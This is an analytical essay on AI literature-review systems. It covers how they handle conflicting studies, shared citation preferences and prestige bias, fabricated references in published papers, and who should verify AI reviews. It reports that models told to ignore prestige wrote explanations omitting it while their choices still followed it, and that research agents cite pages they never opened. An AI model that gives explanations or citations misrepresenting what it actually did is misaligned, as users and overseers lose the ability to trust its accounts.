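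Those systems date from August 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some of the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a report that explains why does, in a sense, what the user asked. But users who start with a mistaken belief have the greatest need to see the other side, because they are the least likely to ask for it.

Developers could catch many of these failures by rerunning the system with the papers in reverse order, and with the question turned around. If the conclusion changes, the system shouldn't present it as what the evidence shows. Running the same question twice would also help, because answers often changed even when the wording was the same.

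### Describing the disagreement and still leaning

A system doesn't have to choose between a verdict and a neutral list. It can say what kind of disagreement it found, what might explain it, which side has the stronger evidence and why, and who dissents. For the coffee trials, this takes three sentences:

> Six of seven small trials found more headaches with caffeinated coffee and one found far fewer, but the results could differ this much by chance alone. The pooled estimate is about 38% more headaches, though the data are consistent with anything from 4% fewer to twice as many. The evidence favors caffeine causing headaches but is not conclusive.

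A standard test of whether results vary more than sampling error would explain gives a p-value of about 0.2 for these seven trials, so their differences could be due to chance. With so few trials, the test could also miss a real difference between them. A system should run such a test before looking for an explanation, because otherwise it may explain a conflict that doesn't exist.

If the conflict is real, an LLM can often suggest a plausible reason. *ExAtlas* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares social science experiments and flags those whose results differ from what similar studies would predict. An LLM then proposes conditions under which each result might hold. Its explanations pointed in the same broad direction as the experts' own in 62% to 81% of cases. Experts can guess wrong too, so agreement with them doesn't make an explanation true. Bao and colleagues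 treat the explanations as starting points for new experiments and show the conflicts to researchers instead of having a model resolve them silently. An AI literature reviewer should do the same and write "the doses differed, which might explain it" unless somebody has tested the explanation.

Stating which side is stronger is the hardest part, and the weak results on substantive conflicts are grounds not to trust a preference stated without a reason. Giving the reason is more useful because the user can check it. "The randomized trial found no benefit, and the two studies that did were in cells" lets a doctor see at once why the trial should count for more. If the system can't give such a reason, it should say that the evidence doesn't favor either side. A certainty grade can show how strong the preference is, so the user can decide whether to act on it, given the consequences of being wrong.

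Naming the dissenters could bring back false balance, so the system should describe their evidence along with their view. "Two small studies without a control group found the opposite" is better than "some scientists disagree", which makes two weak studies sound like half a field. On a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, the system needn't look for a dissenter to quote. If the user asks about a dissenter's claim, the system can explain what the claim was based on and why it failed.

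Describing a disagreement between studies in full takes more space than giving a verdict. A user who wants one line will learn only which way the evidence leans and perhaps the main reason. "Probably inhibits renin, though some tissue studies found the opposite" is short enough for most purposes.

Nobody seems to have tested this rule as a whole, and both kinds of benchmark would misjudge it in some cases. A fairer test would have perhaps ten experts read the same papers and choose a side independently. If nine agreed, the system would have to state their conclusion and mention the one who disagreed. If they split evenly, the system would be marked right for declining to choose and wrong for confidently picking either side.

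## Whether AI reviewers narrow what science attends to

AI-written answers can describe each paper they cite fairly and still direct thousands of readers to the same few papers. Messeri and Crockett predicted in 2024 that AI would push science toward a monoculture, and researchers have since looked for signs of this. Some tested whether AI models pick the same papers. Others measured whether scientists who use AI cite a narrower literature, or whether fields now study fewer questions. The answers to these questions can differ, though people often treat evidence on one as evidence on the others. Models could all pick the same papers while scientists ignored their suggestions, and a field could concentrate on a few topics for reasons unrelated to how anyone searches the literature.

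### Whether models pick the same papers

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested which papers models cite when they can judge them only by their content. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, reassigned the years at random and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews and position pieces. For each piece, the model received 30 randomly chosen papers from the set and could cite at most ten.

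If every paper received the same number of citations, the most-cited tenth (12 papers) would get 10% of them. Random choice gives the top tenth more than that, because some papers are lucky. Each paper has a one-in-four chance of being among the 30 for a given piece and then a one-in-three chance of a random citation, or one in twelve overall. Over 120 pieces it collects 10 citations on average, with a standard deviation of

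$$\sqrt{120 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{11}{12}} \approx 3$$

The luckiest 12 papers end up with 15 or 16 citations each. When Alemohammad and colleagues simulated random choice, the most-cited tenth of papers received 15.6% of citations.

The most-cited tenth of papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of each model's citations. For GPT-5 mini the share was 28.5%, or about 28 citations for each of the 12 papers it cited most. A typical paper came up only about 30 times, so the model cited those 12 almost every time they came up.

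The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration across all the papers, not just the top 12. It adds up the squares of their shares of the citations:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally cited papers that would produce the same concentration. Random choice scored 0.0091, equivalent to about 110 papers. The models scored from 0.0120 to 0.0157, equivalent to 83 and 64 papers respectively. They also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, which almost never happens by chance.

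The models largely favored the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than random choice would. The average correlation in this measure was 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. When two leading models received the same 30 papers, their lists had about twice as many papers in common as expected by chance.

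This agreement limits the benefit of using several companies' models. The table converts the team's results into the average number of papers that two lists of ten share when each list comes from a different random set of 30.

| Who chooses | Papers in common |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.83 |
| One model (average of the eleven) | 1.33 |
| All eleven models, used equally | 1.19 |
| The least concentrated model alone | 1.13 |
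| The best mixture of models | 1.10 |

The best mixture uses only the three least concentrated models and keeps 55% of the excess over random choice. The least concentrated model alone keeps 60%, so adding the other two hardly helps.

Shared preferences do the most harm when they come with shared mistakes. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a simulation in which AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike. Random errors average out as studies accumulate, while shared errors remain. The same arithmetic applies to someone who reads several reviews. If each of $n$ reviews has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average is

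$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten independent reviews reduces the typical error to 32% of a single review's. If the reviews' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten reduces it only to 74%, and averaging even a thousand reduces it only to 71%.

### Whether random choice is the right standard

The models tended to favor papers on core methods and neglect applied ones, such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D. That may be reasonable in a general review of knowledge distillation, since a literature review shouldn't choose its papers at random.

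To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the 120 tasks to eight experts. The experts' top tenth received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% under random choice. (The random figure is higher here because chance concentrates citations more when there are fewer tasks.) The experts only picked papers and didn't write about them, but the models' citations stayed concentrated when the models did the same. Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences don't reflect a relevance that any competent reader would recognize.

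That conclusion depends heavily on one expert, who did 41 of the 53 tasks. The result held without this expert's answers, but that left only 12 tasks. The experts' picks in one half of the tasks barely predicted their picks in the other half, even though the main expert must have seen each paper about ten times. The papers may have been about equally worth citing for such a broad assignment, or the expert may have chosen without much care. An author writing a review under their own name might have stronger preferences.

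In trial runs without the limit of ten citations, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. The test covered one topic, left out very famous and very obscure papers, and skipped the search that decides which papers a real system considers. So there is good evidence, at least for this topic, that models share preferences, but much weaker evidence that those preferences are bad.

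### Famous authors and famous papers

Real systems usually leave authors and citation counts visible. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 250 computer science questions. For each question, each model recommended one of ten papers. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations. The researchers then swapped the authors, journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. After the swap, the originally prestigious papers received only 32.5% of the recommendations.

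In all, the swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran on default settings. The three commercial models changed their recommendations less often (22% to 27%) than the small open ones.

Models that answer from memory rely heavily on famous work. Naser found that the real papers recalled by ten LLMs had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the medians for the fields were 50 to 100.

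A system that searches the literature can narrow attention less. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, put ten questions to Asta, the research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, and repeated them four days later. Of the 262 references in the first round, 56 had more than 100 citations, but 28 had none. Depending on the question, between 34% and 95% of the first round's references came up again in the second. The variation makes searches harder to repeat, but it also spreads attention, since two people with the same question will read partly different papers.

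AI can also broaden attention beyond a researcher's own collaborators while narrowing it toward older, highly cited papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language technology and had six LLMs fill the gaps. The LLMs mostly chose older and more highly cited papers than the original writers had. But the original writers had cited themselves or their direct collaborators 7% to 10% of the time, and the LLMs cited those people less than 2% of the time.

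### What scientists cite after they start using AI

The models' preferences affect science only if people act on them. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied what scientists cited in 2.1 million preprints. They used a program to flag abstracts that an LLM had probably helped to write, and counted authors as adopters from their first flagged paper onward. They then compared changes in adopters' references with changes in those of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

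Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books, though the increase was not statistically significant in one of the three archives. The works they cited were 0.379 years (about four and a half months) younger. These works had 2.34% lower citation impact, so there was no sign that adopters were citing more prominent work.

Microsoft provided a second test in February 2023, when it added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared which arXiv documents people opened from Bing before and after that date, using visitors from Google to account for general trends. Bing's visitors opened books 26.3% more often than the trend at Google would predict. The papers they opened were also slightly newer and had fewer citations.

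Neither comparison proves that AI caused the change. Scientists decide for themselves when to start using an LLM, and some may have moved to a new subject at the same time. The chatbot may have attracted a different kind of user to Bing. The program also detects AI use only in writing, so it counts a biologist who used ChatGPT only to correct their English as an adopter but misses one who used it to find papers and wrote every word alone. The data end in June 2024, before deep research agents became available.

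Authors who write with AI also cited differently from other authors before they could have used it. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 authors and identified those whose abstracts consistently showed fewer signs of AI than a statistical model predicted. Before 2023, these authors already drew on fewer subfields, more often cited sources they had used before, and cited older work (10.5 years old on average, compared with 9.75 for authors whose abstracts matched or exceeded the prediction).

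By 2025–2026, the gap in the age of references had grown from 0.75 to 1.59 years, mainly because authors with more signs of AI were citing newer work. Anyone who compared the two groups only in 2026 would blame AI for the whole gap, though nearly half of it existed before ChatGPT could have affected it. Kusumegi and colleagues largely avoid this mistake by comparing each author with their own past, but their method can't rule out that adopters' habits were already changing.

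Scientists who use LLMs seem to cite a slightly broader literature, but even when each scientist cites more broadly, the group as a whole can cite a narrower range of work. Suppose three chemists each cite two papers, all different, so that together they cite six. They then start using the same AI literature reviewer, and each cites the same four papers. Each list has doubled in length, but the group now cites only four papers. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the type, age and prominence of the cited works, not how much different authors' lists overlap, so this kind of narrowing could have happened without affecting their results.

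Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, analysed 69,209 health informatics papers. Those with signs of LLM help cited more references, from a wider range of topics, but their titles and abstracts were closer to those of the typical paper on their topic. The researchers who wrote them may have asked more conventional questions, or an LLM may only have made their wording more conventional.

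### Whether whole fields are converging

The main evidence that AI narrows whole fields comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 310,957 papers (0.75%) whose research used AI.

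To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into an embedding, the kind of numerical list that OpenScholar uses to match texts by meaning. They then measured how widely random batches of papers were spread. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that fewer of them built on each other's work.

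Citations were also distributed more unequally among AI papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, compared with 0.690 for the rest. The coefficient is 0 when all papers have the same number of citations and nearly 1 when a single paper has them all.

Very little of this research used AI to review literature. The most common methods were older data-analysis tools, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks for images. Hao and colleagues call their results for the LLM era preliminary. The best explanation they found for the narrowing is that scientists use AI where large datasets already exist, and this could narrow science even if nobody used AI to find papers.

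According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". The comparison doesn't quite show that. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so they could cluster around a few subjects while the rest of science covered as many topics as before. If a geologist adds an AI project on earthquake records to their usual work, the AI papers become more clustered, but geology hasn't lost a topic. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

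If scientists apply AI where data are available, an AI system that supplies missing data should widen research. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, seems to have done so. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early-stage drug development has not yet shown a similar increase. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also associates AI use with more novel research, though the association depends on how scientists use AI.

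Two autumn 2026 studies of the literature as a whole seem to disagree. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared papers in eight fields with a fixed-size sample of work from the previous five years. The share of a paper's text that closely resembled a passage in the sample rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers had at least one such passage. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so LLMs may have accelerated it but can't have started it.

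*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pairs of papers differed in their words and technical terms, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the average difference barely changed. Computer science papers have grown more alike, but the trend started well before 2022. Biomedical papers also seemed to be converging, but most of the change disappeared when the team removed standard passages such as licensing notices.

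Both results can be right, because close matches are very rare. In 2025, Doron-Arad and Mossel found 1,310 pairs of papers with matching passages among 7.2 million possible pairs, or about one in 5,500. There were 290 such pairs in 2015. Even this fourfold increase would hardly change an average over ordinary pairs of papers.

### An experiment on groups of scientists

The evidence suggests that models share preferences, that scientists who use them may still read a little more widely than before, and that AI for data analysis draws research toward subjects with plenty of data. These findings are compatible, since people's own habits are narrow too, and a suggestion that is the same for everyone can still be new to each of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI literature reviewers make scientists' reading, and then their research, more alike.

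Chen and colleagues outline a suitable experiment, in which researchers would start from authors' past publications, give randomly selected authors access to AI, and record which sources they consult and cite. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a global randomized field experiment, so a trial of the necessary size is feasible.

The researchers would have to compare participants with one another to detect a monoculture. They could recruit 600 scientists from 60 specialties and give a third an ordinary search engine, a third the same AI literature reviewer, and a third one of several different AI reviewers. They would mainly measure how many references two scientists in the same specialty share. Independent experts would then judge which omitted papers should have been included, because more overlap is an improvement if it means everyone has found the one decisive trial.

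Whether research questions converge is harder to test. Scientists in a specialty influence each other, so the researchers would have to assign whole specialties to use AI or not and follow them for several years. The AI systems would change in the meantime, so the researchers would need to repeat the reading part of the experiment with each new generation.

### Disclosure, alternatives and neglected work

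Developers needn't wait for such an experiment to disclose how their systems select papers. Users would benefit from a list of the papers the system found but did not cite, along with the ranking rule and any limit on the number of references. Even Asta, which is fairly open, doesn't disclose its final selection step. For half the questions that Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked, Asta cited more papers in its report than it had listed as relevant.

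Asking the model to explain its choices is a poor substitute for a log of what the software retrieved and discarded, because the log doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. When Jinadu and colleagues firmly instructed models to ignore prestige, the share of explanations that mentioned it fell from 31.6% to 7.6%. But swapping the prestige details still changed 31.4% of the recommendations, compared with 44.2% without the instruction. A user who read only the explanations would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

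A user who sees only one list of papers can't tell whether other users are being sent to the same ones. The Allen Institute for AI publishes how often Asta cites each paper, based on 113,000 queries and about 4 million citations to 2 million papers. Anyone with such counts can calculate what share of citations goes to the most-cited tenth of papers and see whether it grows. Other companies could publish the same counts without revealing what any individual asked. Of the proposed duties, publishing these counts has the strongest case, because it takes little work and would provide evidence that is now missing.

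Developers could also offer users an alternative selection of papers. A longer list looks more promising than a second model, because the concentration disappeared when models could cite as many papers as they liked. The answer could discuss ten papers and list another twenty with a line on each, although many users will read only the ten. Sending the question to another company's model would change little, given how much the models agree.

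The system could also choose at random among papers it ranks as about equally good, so that different users get different ones. It would have to record each draw so that others could reproduce the answer. Alemohammad and colleagues note that deliberately showing neglected papers more often is also untested.

A general duty to show older and less-cited work is harder to defend. The evidence is mixed on whether older work is being neglected. LLMs that filled gaps in papers chose older references than the authors had, while scientists who adopted LLMs cited newer ones. Some papers also have few citations because they are bad. If the question is whether a drug works, the system should include every sound trial, regardless of age or citation count, so it has no need to diversify its sources. But for a physicist looking for new ways to cool a nanoparticle, a forgotten method may be the most valuable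 item in the answer.

Developers can help both users by no longer favoring fame. OpenScholar, for example, uses citation counts in both its search and its ranking. Software could delete authors, journals and citation counts before the model selects papers and restore them afterward. This is probably more reliable than telling the model to ignore them, since a mild version of that instruction made the three commercial models in Jinadu's test slightly more sensitive to prestige. Deleting these details would not remove the preferences that Alemohammad and colleagues found, because the models they tested never saw the real details.

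Users may gain more from papers that dispute the answer than from merely old or obscure ones. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 19% of human authors' citation sentences contrasted the cited work with their own or disagreed with it, compared with 11% to 17% of the LLMs' sentences. GPT-5.1 wrote more favorably than the human authors did, and giving it live web search hardly changed this. Developers who want critical papers in the answer will probably have to search for them separately.

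## Who has to check an AI review

Anyone who opens the cited papers can catch many of the errors in an AI-written answer. That could be the user, the developer, an author who uses the answer in a publication, or the publisher. Nearly all current rules make authors responsible for checking, but an answer to a private question has no author.

### How often readers open the sources

Users seldom open the sources an AI summary cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of Google users and found that only 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. Users ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one. Some of this is harmless, since few people need a second source for a shop's opening hours.

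Chatbot users check references somewhat more often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of the systems tested. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

Asta's users came for scientific papers but rarely clicked on them. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), the click rate was 5.5% for reports that an LLM had rated high quality and 3.8% for those rated low, so the reports that most needed checking got fewer clicks. Many of the clicks probably came from people who liked the answer and wanted to read more, and the paper itself treats clicks as a sign of success.

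Citations can raise trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

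Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), where checking meant only resting the mouse on a citation number to see the web address. When they had checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A quick look may therefore be enough to remove the unearned trust, but people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to look.

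Expressions of uncertainty also help a little. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an invented AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker, statistically nonsignificant effect.

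### What a spot check can find

Even a conscientious user will rarely check everything. Suppose 5 of the 50 citations in a report are wrong and the user checks 10 at random. The chance of finding at least one bad citation is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{45}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 0.69$$

On average, though, the user finds only one of the five errors, and the chance of catching all five is about 1 in 8,400. A spot check is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to trust a report but a poor way to correct one. A user who finds an error should check the remaining citations or discard the report. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the user would have to check 22 citations, which takes more than an hour at three minutes each.

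Even if a user checks ten citations and finds no errors, the system's usual error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the conventional 95% confidence level. A developer who tested 1,000 citations could estimate a 10% error rate to within about two percentage points. A user can't get that precision from one report, however carefully they check it.

### Fabricated references that reach publication

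When a researcher copies an AI-generated reference into a paper, several people should in principle check it, starting with the researcher. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cited papers suggested by an AI without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly. These samples are small, but a much larger audit suggests that the checks often fail.

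*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million preprints and journal articles. The preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The journal articles came from PubMed Central, a biomedical archive.

Software searched a large index of academic papers for the title of every reference and matched 95.1% of them. An LLM then set aside entries that weren't academic references and helped repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

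An unmatched reference isn't necessarily fabricated. It may be an obscure report, or the software may have garbled its title. Such failures were already common before LLMs, so Zhao and colleagues used the earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated it with a regression, but the idea is simple:

$$\text{fabricated references} \approx N \times (u_{\text{now}} - u_{\text{before}})$$

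Here $N$ is the number of references and $u$ is the share that stays unmatched. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.5% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 0.9% are now. A month with a million references would then contain about 4,000 fabricated ones, though we can't tell from this method which of the 9,000 unmatched references are fabricated.

The unmatched rate was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 2025 papers in the four collections contain 146,932 fabricated references, assuming these trends lasted until December.

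That figure depends on the ordinary failure rate having stayed the same. If authors now cite more works that the databases lack, the figure is too high. It could also be too low, because the check accepts a title that several other papers cite, so a fabricated reference can pass once enough authors have copied it.

Another audit found far fewer fabricated references. According to NZ Optics' *fake citations abound in medical literature*, a team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University identified 4,046 individual fabricated references in PubMed Central's open-access articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao's method gives 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Topaz's count is probably closer to a minimum, since it includes only references the team could identify as fabricated, but the gap is too large to treat 146,932 as a precise figure.

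The two audits show the same trend. Topaz's team also dates the sharpest rise to mid-2024. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in 2026.

Most papers with fabricated references contain only a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think many authors accept a mixture of real and fabricated suggestions without fully checking them. The problem was worse in small teams and among authors with few earlier publications, who are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. Spot checks can easily miss so few fabrications. If only 1 of 50 references is fabricated, checking 10 at random finds it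 20% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv passed its moderation, which isn't designed to audit reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. If both rates applied to the same papers, about two thirds of fabricated references would remain after both moderation and journal publication.

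Government and consulting reports also contain fake citations. Zhao and colleagues point to press coverage of them in a prominent US government report on children's health. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited works that did not exist. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common in these documents than in science, where indexes of papers make references easy to look up.

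### Penalties for authors

Publishers have responded mainly by punishing authors. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. Such evidence includes a fabricated reference or a chatbot's comments left in the text. 404 Media quotes Dietterich as adding that, after the ban, arXiv will accept further papers from these authors only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

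Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can request reinstatement after a year. arXiv asks only some of them for peer-reviewed work, and it typically drops this condition after three such papers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed on the paper. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page, so authors may not know exactly what penalty they face.

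Large conferences in AI research have similar rules. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2026) reports that it used software to look up the references in submitted papers during its 2026 selection process. The software flagged many real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. So at least three people reviewed each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal.

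People have to confirm the results because most of the software's accusations could be false, even if it rarely flags a real reference. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv are fabricated, which would be 3,900 in a million. If the software caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged just 1% of the real references, it would flag about 3,700 fabricated references and nearly 10,000 real ones.

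The Association for Computational Linguistics rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, after final checks found references to nonexistent works. It later required their authors to go through the normal resubmission process. Jessica (2026) reports in the blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, accepted at least 53 papers with fabricated references in 2025. NeurIPS (2026) makes authors responsible for every reference and treats fabricated ones as a violation of its Code of Conduct.

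Jessica asks what one fabricated reference reveals about the rest of a paper. Dietterich answers that "we can't trust anything in the paper". The fabrication rate in manuscripts that arXiv rejected had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in those it accepted, which gives some support for suspicion. But many papers now contain a few fabricated references, and some of those papers must contain sound experiments. A fabricated reference proves that nobody looked it up, but it is much weaker evidence that the data are wrong. The penalty is easier to defend as a deterrent, because looking up a title takes about a minute.

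These penalties may also be hard to apply consistently. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The larger weakness is that the penalties mostly target references that don't exist. A careless author can use a title checker to find and remove fabricated references, yet still cite real papers that don't support the claims they're cited for.

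### What authors have to disclose

Readers could judge a review better if they knew what the AI had done. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says that people remain responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped to produce, and that authors should disclose which tool they used and for what. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* advises editors to ask authors about AI and to remember that some won't admit to using it.

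ICLR requires every paper to have a section on AI, but its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to list only certain tasks, such as generating data or interpreting results. ICLR recommends, but doesn't require, disclosing the use of AI to search for literature and summarize it, so an author could have an AI system find and summarize every cited paper without having to mention it.

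The 2025 position statement by Cochrane and its three partners is stricter. Flemyng and colleagues want authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgment, for example about whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is. Correcting spelling doesn't count. Authors should report

- the tool's name and version, and the date they used it;
- what they used it for, and how they verified its output;
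- the evidence that it is sound enough for this review;
- its limitations, and any interest they have in it.

Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the tool's output. Flemyng and colleagues, who provide a template paragraph, want them to decide all this at the protocol stage.

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), whose guidance helps determine which treatments the health service in England pays for, has taken a similar position since 2024. NICE says that anyone who uses AI to prepare evidence for it should declare and justify that use, and that an informed person should stay involved.

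### Separate duties for reviewers, organizations and developers

The four organizations' statement builds on RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors. Thomas (2025) explains in *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE)* that the work began when people kept asking the researchers which AI tool to use, and they couldn't answer because there was so little evidence.

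*Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, assigns duties by role. People who write reviews remain responsible for them and report their use of AI. Organizations that produce reviews set clear standards and monitor how their staff use AI. Methodologists test AI tools impartially. Developers build and test their tools openly, disclose when the tools work best and where they fail, and keep monitoring them after release.

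Thomas and Hair also distinguish two kinds of checking. For screening and data extraction, where a tool makes thousands of small decisions, a team tests whether the tool performs well enough for that review. For drafted text or a translated search query, a person verifies the output itself. A private user can verify output but usually can't test the tool, because that requires a set of questions with known answers.

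Neither helps much without agreement on how good is good enough, and Thomas and Hair say there is none. Cochrane said the same in 2025, and pointed out that people tend to compare AI with an imaginary human who makes no mistakes. There probably can't be a single threshold, since a missed trial matters more in a review of a drug's rare side effects than in a background section.

### Whether the duty belongs with users

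Developers recommend that users check the output for errors, but checking uses up the time the tool was meant to save. The evidence on clicks also suggests that few users will check. A company that knows this can't reasonably count on users to catch errors.

Developers can reply that they don't know how people will use an answer. The same paragraph on a blood pressure drug may end up in a school essay or influence a prescription, and developers can't read every source as carefully as the riskiest use requires.

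This is a good reason to leave some checks to users, but not all of them. Whether a reference exists, whether its journal has retracted it and whether a quotation matches the source don't depend on who is asking. Software can easily check all three before anyone sees the answer. ICLR checked whether references existed for a whole conference, and a developer has the advantage of fixing a bad reference before it spreads.

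It is harder to decide who should check whether a passage supports a claim, because automated checks still make many mistakes. The developer and the user can share the work if the developer's software flags certain claims and the user reads the sources only for those. A doctor should still read the main trial before changing a treatment.

An author who publishes the answer takes on more responsibility, because the author chose to give it to people who will rely on it without knowing how carefully the AI system produced it. It is reasonable to hold authors responsible for every citation, even if the developer's software has already checked it. Publishers can add an inexpensive lookup of every reference and have people confirm the results, but editors can't do the reading that authors skipped.

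More checking by developers could make users even less careful, since citations alone already raise trust. This is a reason to publish the error rate that remains after the checks, so that people don't assume a "verified" review has no errors.

### Records that developers could supply

The finished answer leaves out much of what users need to know, such as whether the system opened the papers it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that agents mostly cite from search results, which may contain only part of a page. Depending on the question set, OpenAI's Luna opened 9% to 19% of the links it cited, and OpenAI's Sol opened 16% to 30%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 fetched at most 3.5%. Nobody could calculate a rate for Gemini Deep Research because Google's developer interface returns the final report and its links but no record of the browsing.

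A search log would fill this gap. It should record the queries, the papers that the system retrieved and discarded, and the text that the model actually received. Counting opened pages isn't enough, since another agent in the same test visited pages often but got only extracts filtered toward what it was looking for. Most users would never read the log, but an author could attach it to a paper, and a researcher could use it to find the step that caused a wrong answer. If each user keeps their own log, the developer doesn't have to publish anyone's questions.

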